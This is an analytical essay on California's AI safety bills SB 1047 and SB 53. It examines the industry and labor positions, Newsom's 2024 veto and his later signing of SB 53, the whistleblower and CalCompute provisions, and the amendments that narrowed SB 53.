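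Those replies answer the objection about the kill switch but not the one about liability. The original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent harm from versions of its model that others modified for less than $10 million, and no developer can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A company planning to publish a very capable model would have had good reason to hesitate. Whether this was a flaw in the bill depends on how dangerous such a model would be. Lofgren acknowledged that the risks might justify the precaution, but she thought the evidence so far suggested they did not. She cited a federal report from July 2024 that recommended monitoring open models without restricting them.

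Opponents exaggerated the criminal liability. Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", because the bill then required them to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024), replying to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on July 1, called the claim categorically false, since perjury requires a deliberate lie. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered that company officers would have to swear to uncertain predictions, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, as Bustamante noted in a summary of the bill's progress.

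Both sides described the bill's remaining civil liability loosely. The California Chamber compared the bill to making an engine's designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around it. By then the bill required reasonable care, which is a much weaker standard than a guarantee. Wiener had told the investors in July that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe. That appears to have been wrong at the time, because KQED reported that he later removed language allowing suits over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe.

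OpenAI predicted that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. He also recalled that people had predicted an exodus over the state's data privacy law. Andreessen Horowitz countered that the bill's text did not tie its duties to doing business in California, and that state law presumptively stops at the state's borders. If so, a company could escape the bill by moving. Lofgren argued that a company could instead stay where it was and withhold its products from California, as Meta had just done with some models in Europe. Both sides could only argue from precedent, but a company that withheld its products to avoid safety tests would have lost customers in the world's fifth-largest economy.

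Lofgren also cited some of labor's own concerns in arguing against the bill. She wrote that it concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes while largely ignoring existing risks, including nonconsensual deepfakes and "workforce displacement". Wiener answered that the legislature takes up such problems one bill at a time, and listed nine other AI bills then before it, starting with AB 1836, one of SAG-AFTRA's two replica bills. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed bills on that list.

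### Anthropic's qualified support

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cautiously favored the bill. It had offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it, and he accepted many of its changes. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this".

The company most valued the requirement that developers adopt a safety plan and tell the truth about it. It wrote that some developers had no such plan and that nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about theirs. It also welcomed tying a developer's liability to the quality of its plan, although liability was one of the opponents' main complaints. It still worried about the state's power over auditors, the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and whistleblower protections that it thought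 people could abuse.

Anthropic's view that the burden was "feasible" is better evidence than a prediction from a trade association whose members the bill mostly did not cover, because Anthropic expected to have to obey the law. But Anthropic was not neutral, since it already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required and complying would have cost it less than a competitor without one. Anthropic also partly blamed the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it thought had been slow to take the risk of unnecessary burdens seriously.

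### The final votes

The opposition did not stop SB 1047 in the legislature. The final votes were 48–16 in the Assembly, where 15 members did not vote, and 30–9 in the Senate, according to the official history reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener reported the last Senate vote as 29–9 and, in an earlier release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, the Assembly vote as 49–15. Ghaffary reported 41–9 for the Assembly. These differing figures are probably early counts, since members can add or change votes after the first tally.

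Rivas, whom Lofgren and Eshoo had asked to stop the bill, voted for it. So did two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The bill did exempt models that cost less than $100 million to train, unless someone had made them by fine-tuning a covered model at great expense. The state agency that could adjust the bill's computing threshold had no power to lower the $100 million minimum.

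But this is a reason to regulate more models, and the veto kept the bill from regulating any. Covering small models would also have brought in the startups that opponents said they wanted to protect. The trade associations had made both complaints in their May letter, calling the definition "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow".

Newsom presented the issue as a choice between regulating by size and regulating by "the system's actual risks", but SB 1047 did both. Developers of models above a size threshold would have had to run tests, and their next obligations would have depended on the results. Wiener had defended the threshold in July as a clear way to exempt models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. A year after the veto, Newsom accepted the same computing threshold in the lighter SB 53.

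Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". The law firm Covington & Burling compared this reasoning to the risk-based approach of Colorado's AI law. Such criteria work well for software that screens job applicants or patients, but badly for the harms in SB 1047, because a person looking for help with a pathogen could use an ordinary chatbot and no sensitive data. The bill would have required developers to test whether a model could cause critical harm, whatever else the model did, and did not regulate individual functions.

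Newsom's other main objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", presumably meaning a study of how fast AI's abilities were growing and where they were heading. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical support "patently absurd" in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. In August he had cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Anthropic had told Newsom that its work with biodefense and cybersecurity experts suggested that serious misuse was perhaps one to three years away. But Lofgren saw little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models.

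Both sides could be right, since Lofgren was describing the present and the others were forecasting. No publicly released model had yet reached the bill's computing threshold, according to Wiener's July letter, so nobody could measure the dangers of the models it would cover. The bill's tests, records and audits were a way to gather evidence about those dangers. Newsom pointed instead to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was still developing its guidance, and to risk analyses by his own agencies.

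Newsom supported the bill's aims in much of the rest of his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors must face severe, enforceable consequences, both of which SB 1047 provided for. He promised to work with the legislature and outside experts on another approach, and said the same day that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He kept the promise, first with an expert working group and then with SB 53.

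Newsom did not simply adopt the opponents' case, as a comparison with their main arguments shows.

| Opponents' argument | Newsom's treatment of it in the veto message |
|---|---|
| Size is a poor guide to danger | His main objection |
| The evidence and testing methods are immature | His other main objection |
| The bill will damage California's AI industry | A general warning about curtailing innovation; nothing about companies leaving |
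| Only Washington should regulate these risks | Rejected: a California-only approach "may well be warranted" |
| Developers should not be liable for others' misuse | Not mentioned |
| The bill will harm open-source AI | Not mentioned |

### Why he may have done it

The simplest explanation is that Newsom believed what he wrote. He had raised similar doubts in an onstage interview at Salesforce's conference on September 17. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He said he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and described some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature as "more surgical". By KQED's count, he signed 17 bills on generative AI that year, so he was willing to regulate the technology.

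But in his speech, Newsom talked about California's competitive position and a "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers, according to Covington & Burling. His veto message twelve days later was mostly about whether the bill would keep people safe. The economic worry probably mattered more than the message suggests. Wiener also told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his own while the bill was in the legislature. Governors often stay out of a bill until it reaches them, but if the thresholds were the real obstacle, Newsom's staff had more than six months to ask for different ones.

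Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said the veto demonstrated the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described an "intense lobbying campaign" to defeat the bill, and KQED reported that industry insiders on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities all lobbied the governor's office heavily. So both the companies and the bill's supporters had access, and nothing public shows that a donation or a threat changed Newsom's mind.

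Thad Kousser, the San Diego political scientist, suggested to KQED that industry pressure could have worked without anything improper. Many people in Sacramento lack the technical knowledge to predict what a bill like SB 1047 would do, he said, and after hearing so many industry voices call it dangerous, they may have decided that a veto was safer. This is the most plausible explanation for the veto. It fits the call for more analysis in Newsom's veto message, and it helps explain why the unions had so little influence. They could tell Newsom that their members wanted the bill, but not whether its critics were right about the technology.

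The case for Pelosi's influence is mostly circumstantial. Like Wiener, she represented San Francisco, and Politico reported speculation that she opposed the bill because Wiener might run against her daughter to succeed her. Pelosi denied it, telling KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Even if the speculation was correct, it would explain her motives, not Newsom's. Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned", as Pelosi had, but several trade associations had also used that word.

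Newsom's veto message echoes Lofgren more clearly. In an August letter, she had supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words to describe the federal AI Safety Institute's work. Both also wrote that the field was "still in its infancy". Whoever drafted the message had probably read her letter or something based on it. The shared wording doesn't show whether she persuaded Newsom or only supplied language for a decision he had already made. Either way, opposition from eight House Democrats and a former speaker had made it much easier for him to veto a Democratic bill without appearing to side with the companies against his own party.

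Newsom's national ambition is the weakest explanation for the veto, because it could have led him either way. KQED reported that some people wondered whether Newsom, a possible future presidential candidate, was reluctant to make enemies among those getting rich from AI. Kousser thought he would also consider how people would judge the decision in five or ten years. A candidate might want the industry's money, but might equally want credit for the country's first major AI safety law, especially if voters liked it.

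### What the veto cost him

In their release on the veto, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had all backed the bill, claimed that 77% of California voters supported the bill too. Gandhi had cited the same figure in August, but for likely voters. Neither source included the question's wording. Wikipedia's article on the bill mentions three more California polls by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation.

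Few voters are likely to have known the details of SB 1047, so pollsters had to describe it to them, and the description could easily determine their answers. The 77% is best read as support for the general idea of testing powerful AI for safety. The U.S. Chamber cited a survey to tell Newsom that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI. That figure doesn't show what their owners thought of the bill, which did not regulate businesses merely for using AI.

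A governor also takes little political risk in vetoing a bill that polls well if its supporters do not act on their views. The sponsors reported that over 7,000 people had signed a petition for the bill, a small number for a state of California's size.

The unions could have made the veto more damaging for Newsom, but they reacted quietly. None of the five labor organisations that had backed SB 1047 is known to have issued a statement on the veto. The closest thing to a reply was a comment from SAG-AFTRA's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, in Variety's report on the veto, though he may have made it beforehand. Bennett praised the bill for covering only extremely powerful and expensive systems, the same feature Newsom objected to, and asked, "Why not regulate at that level?" Wiener's statement thanked Hollywood, women's groups and youth activists for speaking up, but did not mention unions.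 No union is known to have asked the legislature to override the veto or to have withdrawn support from Newsom over it.

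## Which unions backed SB 53, and what was in it for workers?

Three labor bodies were on record supporting SB 53 when the legislature passed it in September 2025: the Labor Federation, SEIU California and the District Council of Iron Workers. All three had also backed SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA and UFCW, the other two unions listed as supporters of SB 1047 in 2024, are not among SB 53's registered supporters. SB 53 included three seats for labor on a planning body and protections for some whistleblowers at AI companies. Neither provision did much for the members of the unions that supported the bill, and those unions said very little about why they backed it.

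### When each union joined

In the spring of 2025, SB 53 consisted only of whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute. Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents in July, after the working group report came out. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for an April 8 hearing, lists no unions among the bill's 16 supporters, which include its three sponsors (Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action).

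Nobody had filed opposition by then either. According to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025), the committee put SB 53 on its consent calendar, a list of uncontested bills that members approve together without debate. Unions therefore had little reason to hurry to support the bill.

SEIU California and the Iron Workers registered their support within the next three months. Both are on the list of supporters that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published for its July 16 hearing. The Labor Federation is not on that list, but CalMatters reported that its representative, Ivan Fernandez, spoke in favor of the bill that morning.

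On August 7 the sponsors sent a joint letter supporting SB 53 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Encode (2025) published the letter, which has 34 signatories, including Fernandez for the Federation and Keith Dunn for the Iron Workers. SEIU did not sign, although it had already registered its support.

All three labor bodies are on both official lists from September, one in the Senate floor analysis and the other in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Both lists misspell one name as "SEIU Califonia", as the July list did, so staff probably copied all three lists from the same entry, and they are not fully independent evidence. The September lists do show that no union had withdrawn its support in the first days after the major amendments of September 5.

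| Labor organisation | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers (California district council) | Registered support in the spring | On the July list; signed the August 7 letter; on both September lists |
| SEIU California | Registered support by June 18; spoke at two hearings | On the July list and both September lists |
| The Labor Federation | First known as a supporter on the day of the veto | Spoke on July 16; signed the August 7 letter; on both September lists |
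| SAG-AFTRA | Wrote to Newsom after the final vote | On none of these lists or letters |
| UFCW | First known as a supporter on the day of the veto | On none of these lists or letters |

The Federation's record changed the most between the two bills. There is no known record of its involvement with SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. By mid-July 2025 it was on record supporting SB 53, before the Assembly's floor vote and while members could still amend the bill. It was probably the most useful addition to the list of supporters.

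### What the unions did for it

The unions again let the sponsors argue for the bill. At the July 16 hearing, the main witnesses for SB 53 were Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action and Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur whose startup became Google Docs. Seven people then stated their support. Fernandez, the second of them, gave his name and organisation and said it supported the bill. Nobody spoke for SEIU, which had sent someone to both of SB 1047's Assembly policy hearings the year before.

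No union spoke when the same committee heard the bill again on September 11, according to CalMatters. Adam Billen of Encode and Olle were the main witnesses, and representatives of the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the philanthropic Omidyar Network also stated their support. The unions' absence probably means little. The Assembly had sent the bill back to committee because of amendments six days earlier, so there was little time to arrange speakers, and the hearing was short.

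The September analyses gave the unions little more space. The privacy committee wrote that "a large coalition of civil society, labor, AI safety groups, and Anthropic" supported the bill. But it filled its section on supporters' arguments with a letter from Anthropic, and so did the Assembly floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Neither explained why the unions supported the bill, though the committee included them in its list of 56 supporters, which has Encode three times under different names.

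On September 24, with the bill on Newsom's desk, 23 organisations wrote to ask him to sign it. No union signed this letter, which Encode (2025) also published, but that is weak evidence that labor had lost interest. The sponsors had evidently aimed the letter at a different audience, since it compares AI to social media and its effects on children, and most signatories are child safety, youth or privacy groups. A union could also have written to Newsom separately, as SAG-AFTRA had done in 2024.

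### SAG-AFTRA's own bills

SAG-AFTRA had no registered position on SB 53 as of September 11. It spent the year on bills much closer to its members' work, mainly AB 412, which would require generative AI developers to tell copyright owners about the use of their work in training. Developers would have to set up a process for answering owners' requests, and owners could sue a developer that failed to respond.

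SAG-AFTRA sponsored AB 412 with the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors. On March 18, SAG-AFTRA's secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, spoke at a Sacramento press conference announcing the bill and testified for it before the Assembly privacy committee later that day, according to SAG-AFTRA (2025). Fisher argued that AI companies should not be free to use other people's intellectual property "in the dark". The committee passed the bill with amendments.

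The union did much more for AB 412 than for SB 1047. It had written a letter for SB 1047 after the last vote, but it helped bring AB 412 forward and sent a senior officer to testify before the first committee vote. Unions normally give this kind of support to bills that affect their members' income, so the 2024 endorsement looks more like an exception than the start of a wider interest in AI safety.

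SAG-AFTRA did not add its name to SB 53, though it had ample opportunity. AB 412's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that heard SB 53 in July and September. Nothing suggests that the union objected to the bill. It may have thought that SB 53 did not need its help. In 2024, its leaders and famous members backed SB 1047 when Newsom was undecided and opponents were pressing him for a veto. In 2025, his administration helped negotiate SB 53's final amendments, as Billen told the committee, so there was less need for a celebrity campaign. The Labor Federation's support may also have seemed to cover performers, since the federation includes entertainment unions.

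AB 412 did not become law in 2025. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) notes that this was the first year of a two-year session, and AB 412 was among the bills that could continue into 2026. SAG-AFTRA had more success with SB 683, which Newsom signed in October 2025. The law helps people get a quick court order against someone who uses their name, voice or likeness without permission.

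### Labor's seats on the CalCompute consortium

SB 53 gives unions a formal role only in the consortium that is supposed to plan CalCompute. The Speaker of the Assembly chooses three of its 14 members from "impacted workforce labor organizations". Four others come from universities and national laboratories, four are technology experts, and three represent public interests such as ethics and consumer rights. Labor would hold about a fifth of the seats, so it could express its views but not block anything. Members are unpaid, and the consortium dissolves once it has delivered its report.

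The report must also recommend how the state can "prioritize the use of the current public sector workforce" in creating and running CalCompute, analyze California's technology workforce, and suggest fair ways for people to enter it. An early version of the bill, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), required the consortium to obey all relevant labor laws, which would have applied anyway.

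The workforce clause had obvious appeal for SEIU, whose members include state employees, because public-sector unions generally want governments to assign technical work to their own staff rather than to contractors. But the clause only calls for recommendations, about a computing cluster that did not yet exist. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Government Operations Agency, which was in charge of the consortium planning the cluster, put the consortium's cost at $2.5 million and expected contract workers to handle even that workload because the deadline was so short.

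The Iron Workers could hope for construction jobs if the state eventually built a new data center. That is a distant prospect because SB 53 authorizes a plan but no construction, and it calls for the consortium to place CalCompute within the University of California if possible.

CalCompute's supporters did not present it as a labor measure. Olle discussed it at both hearings, focusing on access to computing power. She said Stanford had only about 300 of the specialized chips that AI research needs, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. She came closest to discussing employment in July, when she said private companies were drawing California's technical graduates away from public problems. When the Assembly passed the bill, Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) named researchers, startups and public institutions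 as CalCompute's users.

Labor's three seats also depended on money that SB 53 did not provide. The CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature appropriates funds for it, and the Speaker cannot fill the seats until then. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027, so it would have needed money and members well before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the legislature provided the money or whether the Speaker appointed anyone from labor.

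The bill's other parts would have created a few public jobs, but too few to explain a large union's support. In August 2025 the state Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight new positions, including attorneys, analysts and legal secretaries, for its duties under the bill. The September amendments made that estimate out of date by moving incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services.

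### Which workers can blow the whistle

The whistleblower protections are more substantial and do not depend on a budget appropriation. California already protected any employee who reported a suspected violation of the law. The sponsors and their allies argued in April that this was not enough, because AI was so lightly regulated that a company could do something very dangerous without breaking any law. An employee who reported it might have no protection. Broad non-disclosure agreements could also discourage employees from going to the authorities.

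SB 53 fills part of that gap. It protects covered employees who report that they reasonably believe a developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the bill's disclosure rules. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Developers cannot use contracts or company policies to stop them, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on any investigation. SB 1047 would also have let employees report to the state's Labor Commissioner, whom SB 53 does not list.

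The April version also favored employees who sued. They would have had to show only that their report contributed to the company's retaliation. The company would then have had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. This matters because an employer can usually find another reason to dismiss someone.

The group of people the bill protected changed during the year. In April it covered any employee of a company that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. By August 20, according to the appropriations committee, it covered "employees and contractors, among others". The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happened to find a danger would have to rely on the older law.

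The September 5 amendments removed protections for contractors. The privacy committee warned that this left out auditors and "red-teamers", who attack a model to find its weaknesses, if they work for outside firms. The gap is serious because outside testers are among the people most likely to discover that a model is dangerous, and a company can end a contractor's work more easily than it can dismiss an employee.

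In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to a definition of "employee" that included contractors. They feared it would lead to "misclassification", meaning disputes over whether a contractor is legally an employee. They suggested protecting both employees and contractors under a new term, "covered person". The final bill instead used the term "covered employee", which left contractors out. Neither the September analyses nor the hearing shows who proposed excluding them.

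No union objected to the amendments at the September 11 hearing, and all three stayed on the list of supporters, although the line between employees and contractors has long been one of the main disputes between California's unions and businesses. The unions may not have had time to respond, since the hearing came only six days after the amendments. Those supporting the bill also probably had few members among the people who lost protection.

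The trade groups still opposed the whistleblower section after it no longer covered contractors. They argued in September that California did not need a special rule for one industry, because its Labor Code already protected workers who reported unsafe working conditions. That law would not help much with the risks in SB 53. A researcher who thinks a model could help someone build a biological weapon is worried about the public, and the researcher's own workplace may be safe.

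### Why the unions may have supported it

The bill's documents give direct evidence of only one motive, public safety. The August 7 letter, which the Labor Federation and the Iron Workers signed, argued that "the benefits of avoiding catastrophic harm" greatly outweighed the bill's cost. It said AI developers themselves had warned of serious risks, and that no law required them to tell the public how they were managing those risks. It also praised SB 53 for following the recommendations of Newsom's working group.

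However, the letter reflects the sponsors' thinking more than labor's. The three sponsors signed it first, and the Senate floor analysis attributes the same text to the Secure AI Project and its allies. The letter never mentions jobs, the labor seats or the public workforce. It says the signatories are "excited" about AI's potential to improve public services, a subject that a labor federation writing on its own would probably have raised differently. The Federation and the Iron Workers were willing to endorse the case for safety, but their signatures do not show that safety persuaded them.

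The two organisations also signed in support of an earlier, stronger version of the bill. Their letter described the July 17 version, which still protected contractors and would have required independent audits from 2030. The September amendments removed both provisions. SEIU did not sign the letter, so there is even less evidence in its case.

The provisions for workers may have helped win union support, but the timing suggests that they were not decisive. No union was listed as a supporter in April, when SB 53 contained little besides whistleblower protections and CalCompute. By September, contractors had lost their protection, yet all three unions were listed as supporters. Neither fact proves much alone, because the bill faced no opposition in April and the unions had only days to react in September. Together, they make it hard to argue that the unions backed the bill mainly in exchange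 for those provisions.

Distrust of large technology companies is a plausible motive, and it was part of SAG-AFTRA members' case for SB 1047. The Labor Federation also wanted more regulation of AI in 2025. It was sponsoring SB 7, a bill on employers' use of automated decision systems, in the same legislature, and would naturally favor a bill that made the largest developers disclose more.

The Federation also had a reason to do favors, because it needed votes and allies for its own bill, SB 7. Signing and writing a short statement for Wiener's bill took very little effort. Legislators and advocacy groups often help each other this way without an explicit bargain, so the lack of a document recording one is not strong evidence against this explanation. The explanation fits the Iron Workers less well, who had supported SB 1047 before any other union did and whose stake in either bill is still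 hard to identify.

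## Why did Newsom sign SB 53?

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the decision was much easier. The new bill followed advice from experts he had chosen, and his staff had worked on its final wording. The largest AI companies had already promised to do most of what it required, and no leading developer registered opposition. Unions supported the bill, but Newsom, Wiener and the main news reports of the signing gave them no credit for it.

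### The working group report

After the veto, Newsom convened a group led by three academics: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025 and revised it after public comment, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out on June 17.

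The report described its approach as "trust but verify". Developers would still choose their own safety methods, but they would have to disclose them publicly, and outsiders would be able to check. A law firm's summary, Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), lists the subjects on which the group wanted more openness, including risks and safeguards, cybersecurity, testing before release, effects after release and the sources of training data. SB 53 covers the first three.

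The group used the tobacco industry as a warning. Cigarette companies concealed what they knew about lung cancer, and AI developers likewise know more about their models' dangers than anyone else. But the group thought disclosure alone was not enough, because a company can disclose only what it knows. It called third-party risk assessment "essential", arguing that outside evaluators are more numerous and diverse than a company's own staff and have no commercial ties to the company.

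The report also gave Newsom the kind of evidence he had found missing from SB 1047, some of it from the companies themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July that the report quoted Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which said that versions due within months might significantly help with major cyberattacks. The report also quoted OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Because these were warnings about future models rather than records of harm, they did not prove that a catastrophe was likely, but they made it harder for the industry to call the risks imaginary.

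Wiener built the working group's main recommendations into SB 53 in July, although the group did not endorse any bill. The committee added more that month with his agreement. The law Newsom signed follows the report less closely than the July version did.

| What the report recommended | SB 53 in mid-July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about risks, safeguards and tests | Large developers publish a detailed safety protocol and the results of their risk assessments | Large developers publish a simpler framework and summaries of their assessments |
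| Risk assessment by third parties | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits; developers describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Incident reporting, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Developers must report, and the public may. Any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts | The same, but a theft counts only if it results in death or injury |
| Protection for whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Employees and contractors | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
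| Thresholds that the state can update, and caution about tests based on a company's size | The Attorney General can redefine "large developer"; revenue test of $100 million | The legislature decides, with advice from the Department of Technology; revenue test of $500 million |
| Oversight of models that companies use internally | Developers publish their risk assessments | Large developers send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |

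### The amendments of September 5

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways amendments had narrowed the bill since July, and said they were meant "to address opposition concerns". It did not say which opponents had asked for which changes. The best guide to that is a letter the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association sent after the amendments, in which they thanked Wiener for some changes and objected to the provisions that remained.

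The audit requirement was in SB 53 for less than two months before it was dropped. The committee added it in July because the working group favored outside assessment and because New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting its governor's decision, also required audits. Auditors would have checked only whether a company was following its own safety protocol. The committee set a 2030 start date to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. No public document shows who asked Wiener to drop the requirement. Without audits, the Attorney General relies mainly on whistleblowers, the companies' own documents and reported incidents to learn whether a company has broken its framework.

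The committee had also added the $100 million threshold in July to spare startups, taking the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published that month. Nobody is on record as asking for $500 million. The three trade associations wanted no revenue test at all. They had support from the working group, which had warned that tests based on a company's size might miss small developers with powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

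The September text also extended reporting duties to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, which had none under the July version. The final version requires every frontier developer to report critical incidents and publish a short transparency report.

The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The trade associations are the most likely source of this change, because they still complained about the penalties afterwards. They called $1 million "excessive" for what might be a paperwork error, and repeated an earlier request for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, which the final bill did not grant. New York's bill at the time allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

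Earlier versions of the bill let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation. The bill's sponsors had defended this power as a direct application of the report, which said the state should be able to update its thresholds or replace them with different measures. Under the final bill, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them. That process could be too slow to keep pace with the technology, as Newsom said in 2024 that rules should. No document shows who requested this change either.

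The amendments stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves. The industry had long complained about a patchwork of laws, but again there is no record of anyone asking for this change. It was probably the smallest concession, since a company training a frontier model was always more likely to face rules from a state or national government than from a city.

Some less noticed changes may matter more. The July version would have required a developer to report any theft of its model's weights. The final text counts a theft as a critical safety incident only once it has hurt someone, even though the thief may already have a copy of the model. The working group had wanted the state to learn from near misses, as regulators do in other fields. But another change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a "catastrophic" risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries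 to more than 50.

The trade associations did not get everything they wanted. They asked for language stating that a developer was not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified, and for more time to investigate incidents before reporting them. They also thought quarterly reports on the risks of internal use were unnecessary. The final bill makes quarterly reports the default but lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule.

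Newsom's office helped shape the final text, although nobody has said publicly which changes it wanted. Johnson reported the office's involvement in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a CalMatters summary of the bill, citing Encode, one of the sponsors. Encode's Adam Billen had also told the Assembly committee about the administration's role, so both accounts come from Encode. Wiener separately confirmed it on the day of the signing, when he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation" in the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

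This was a major change from 2024, when Wiener says the governor's office did not engage with his office. Johnson still thought it unclear whether Newsom would sign. But a governor has little reason to negotiate the wording of a bill he intends to veto, and after the negotiations Newsom could no longer easily object to how Wiener had drafted it.

### Where the industry stood

The two official analyses from the last week of the session disagree about several organisations.

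| | Assembly committee analysis, September 11 | Senate floor analysis, September 12 | Reported reaction to the signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support | Not listed | "Proud to have worked with Senator Wiener" |
| OpenAI | Not listed | Not listed | Favorable, "if implemented correctly" |
| Meta | Not listed | Not listed | "A positive step" |
| Google | Not listed | Not listed | None found |
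| Andreessen Horowitz | Not listed | Not listed | None found |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Computer and Communications Industry Association | Oppose unless amended | Oppose | None found |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Not listed, but staff quoted its letter | None found |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose | Oppose | Will work to prevent "undue burdens" |

Most of the differences have simple explanations. The Senate floor analysis has only one category for opponents, so it could not show that the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed the bill conditionally. The list probably omits Anthropic because Senate staff checked it on September 9, the day before *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) reported the company's endorsement.

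OpenAI's position is harder to establish. Johnson named it among the bill's opponents and said they wanted a national policy instead. But Politico's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Meta "did not publicly oppose" the bill. It also described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with both companies. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI argued privately for federal rules without registering opposition. After the signing, an OpenAI spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the law was a path toward "harmonization with the federal government", which the company considered the most effective approach to AI safety.

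Anthropic is the only leading developer known to have endorsed SB 53 before it passed. After Newsom signed it, Meta praised the law as "a positive step" toward balanced regulation. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* took this as a sign that other developers had come to support Wiener's effort, but the evidence is thin, because by then criticism could no longer stop the bill and might have annoyed a governor whose cooperation Meta would need.

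Google and Andreessen Horowitz had both worked against SB 1047, but neither registered a position on SB 53. They may not have been neutral, since a company can leave public opposition to its trade associations, and official lists do not record private meetings.

Anthropic supported SB 53 much more firmly than it had supported SB 1047 in 2024, when it was "not certain" that the bill's benefits outweighed its costs. In its letter, it criticized the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said SB 53 would formalize what it and other developers already did. It wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar safety policies, but that competition could tempt companies to weaken them, and a law would hold every company to the same standard. This argument has merit, although Anthropic, as in 2024, stood to gain from a law that required what it already did.

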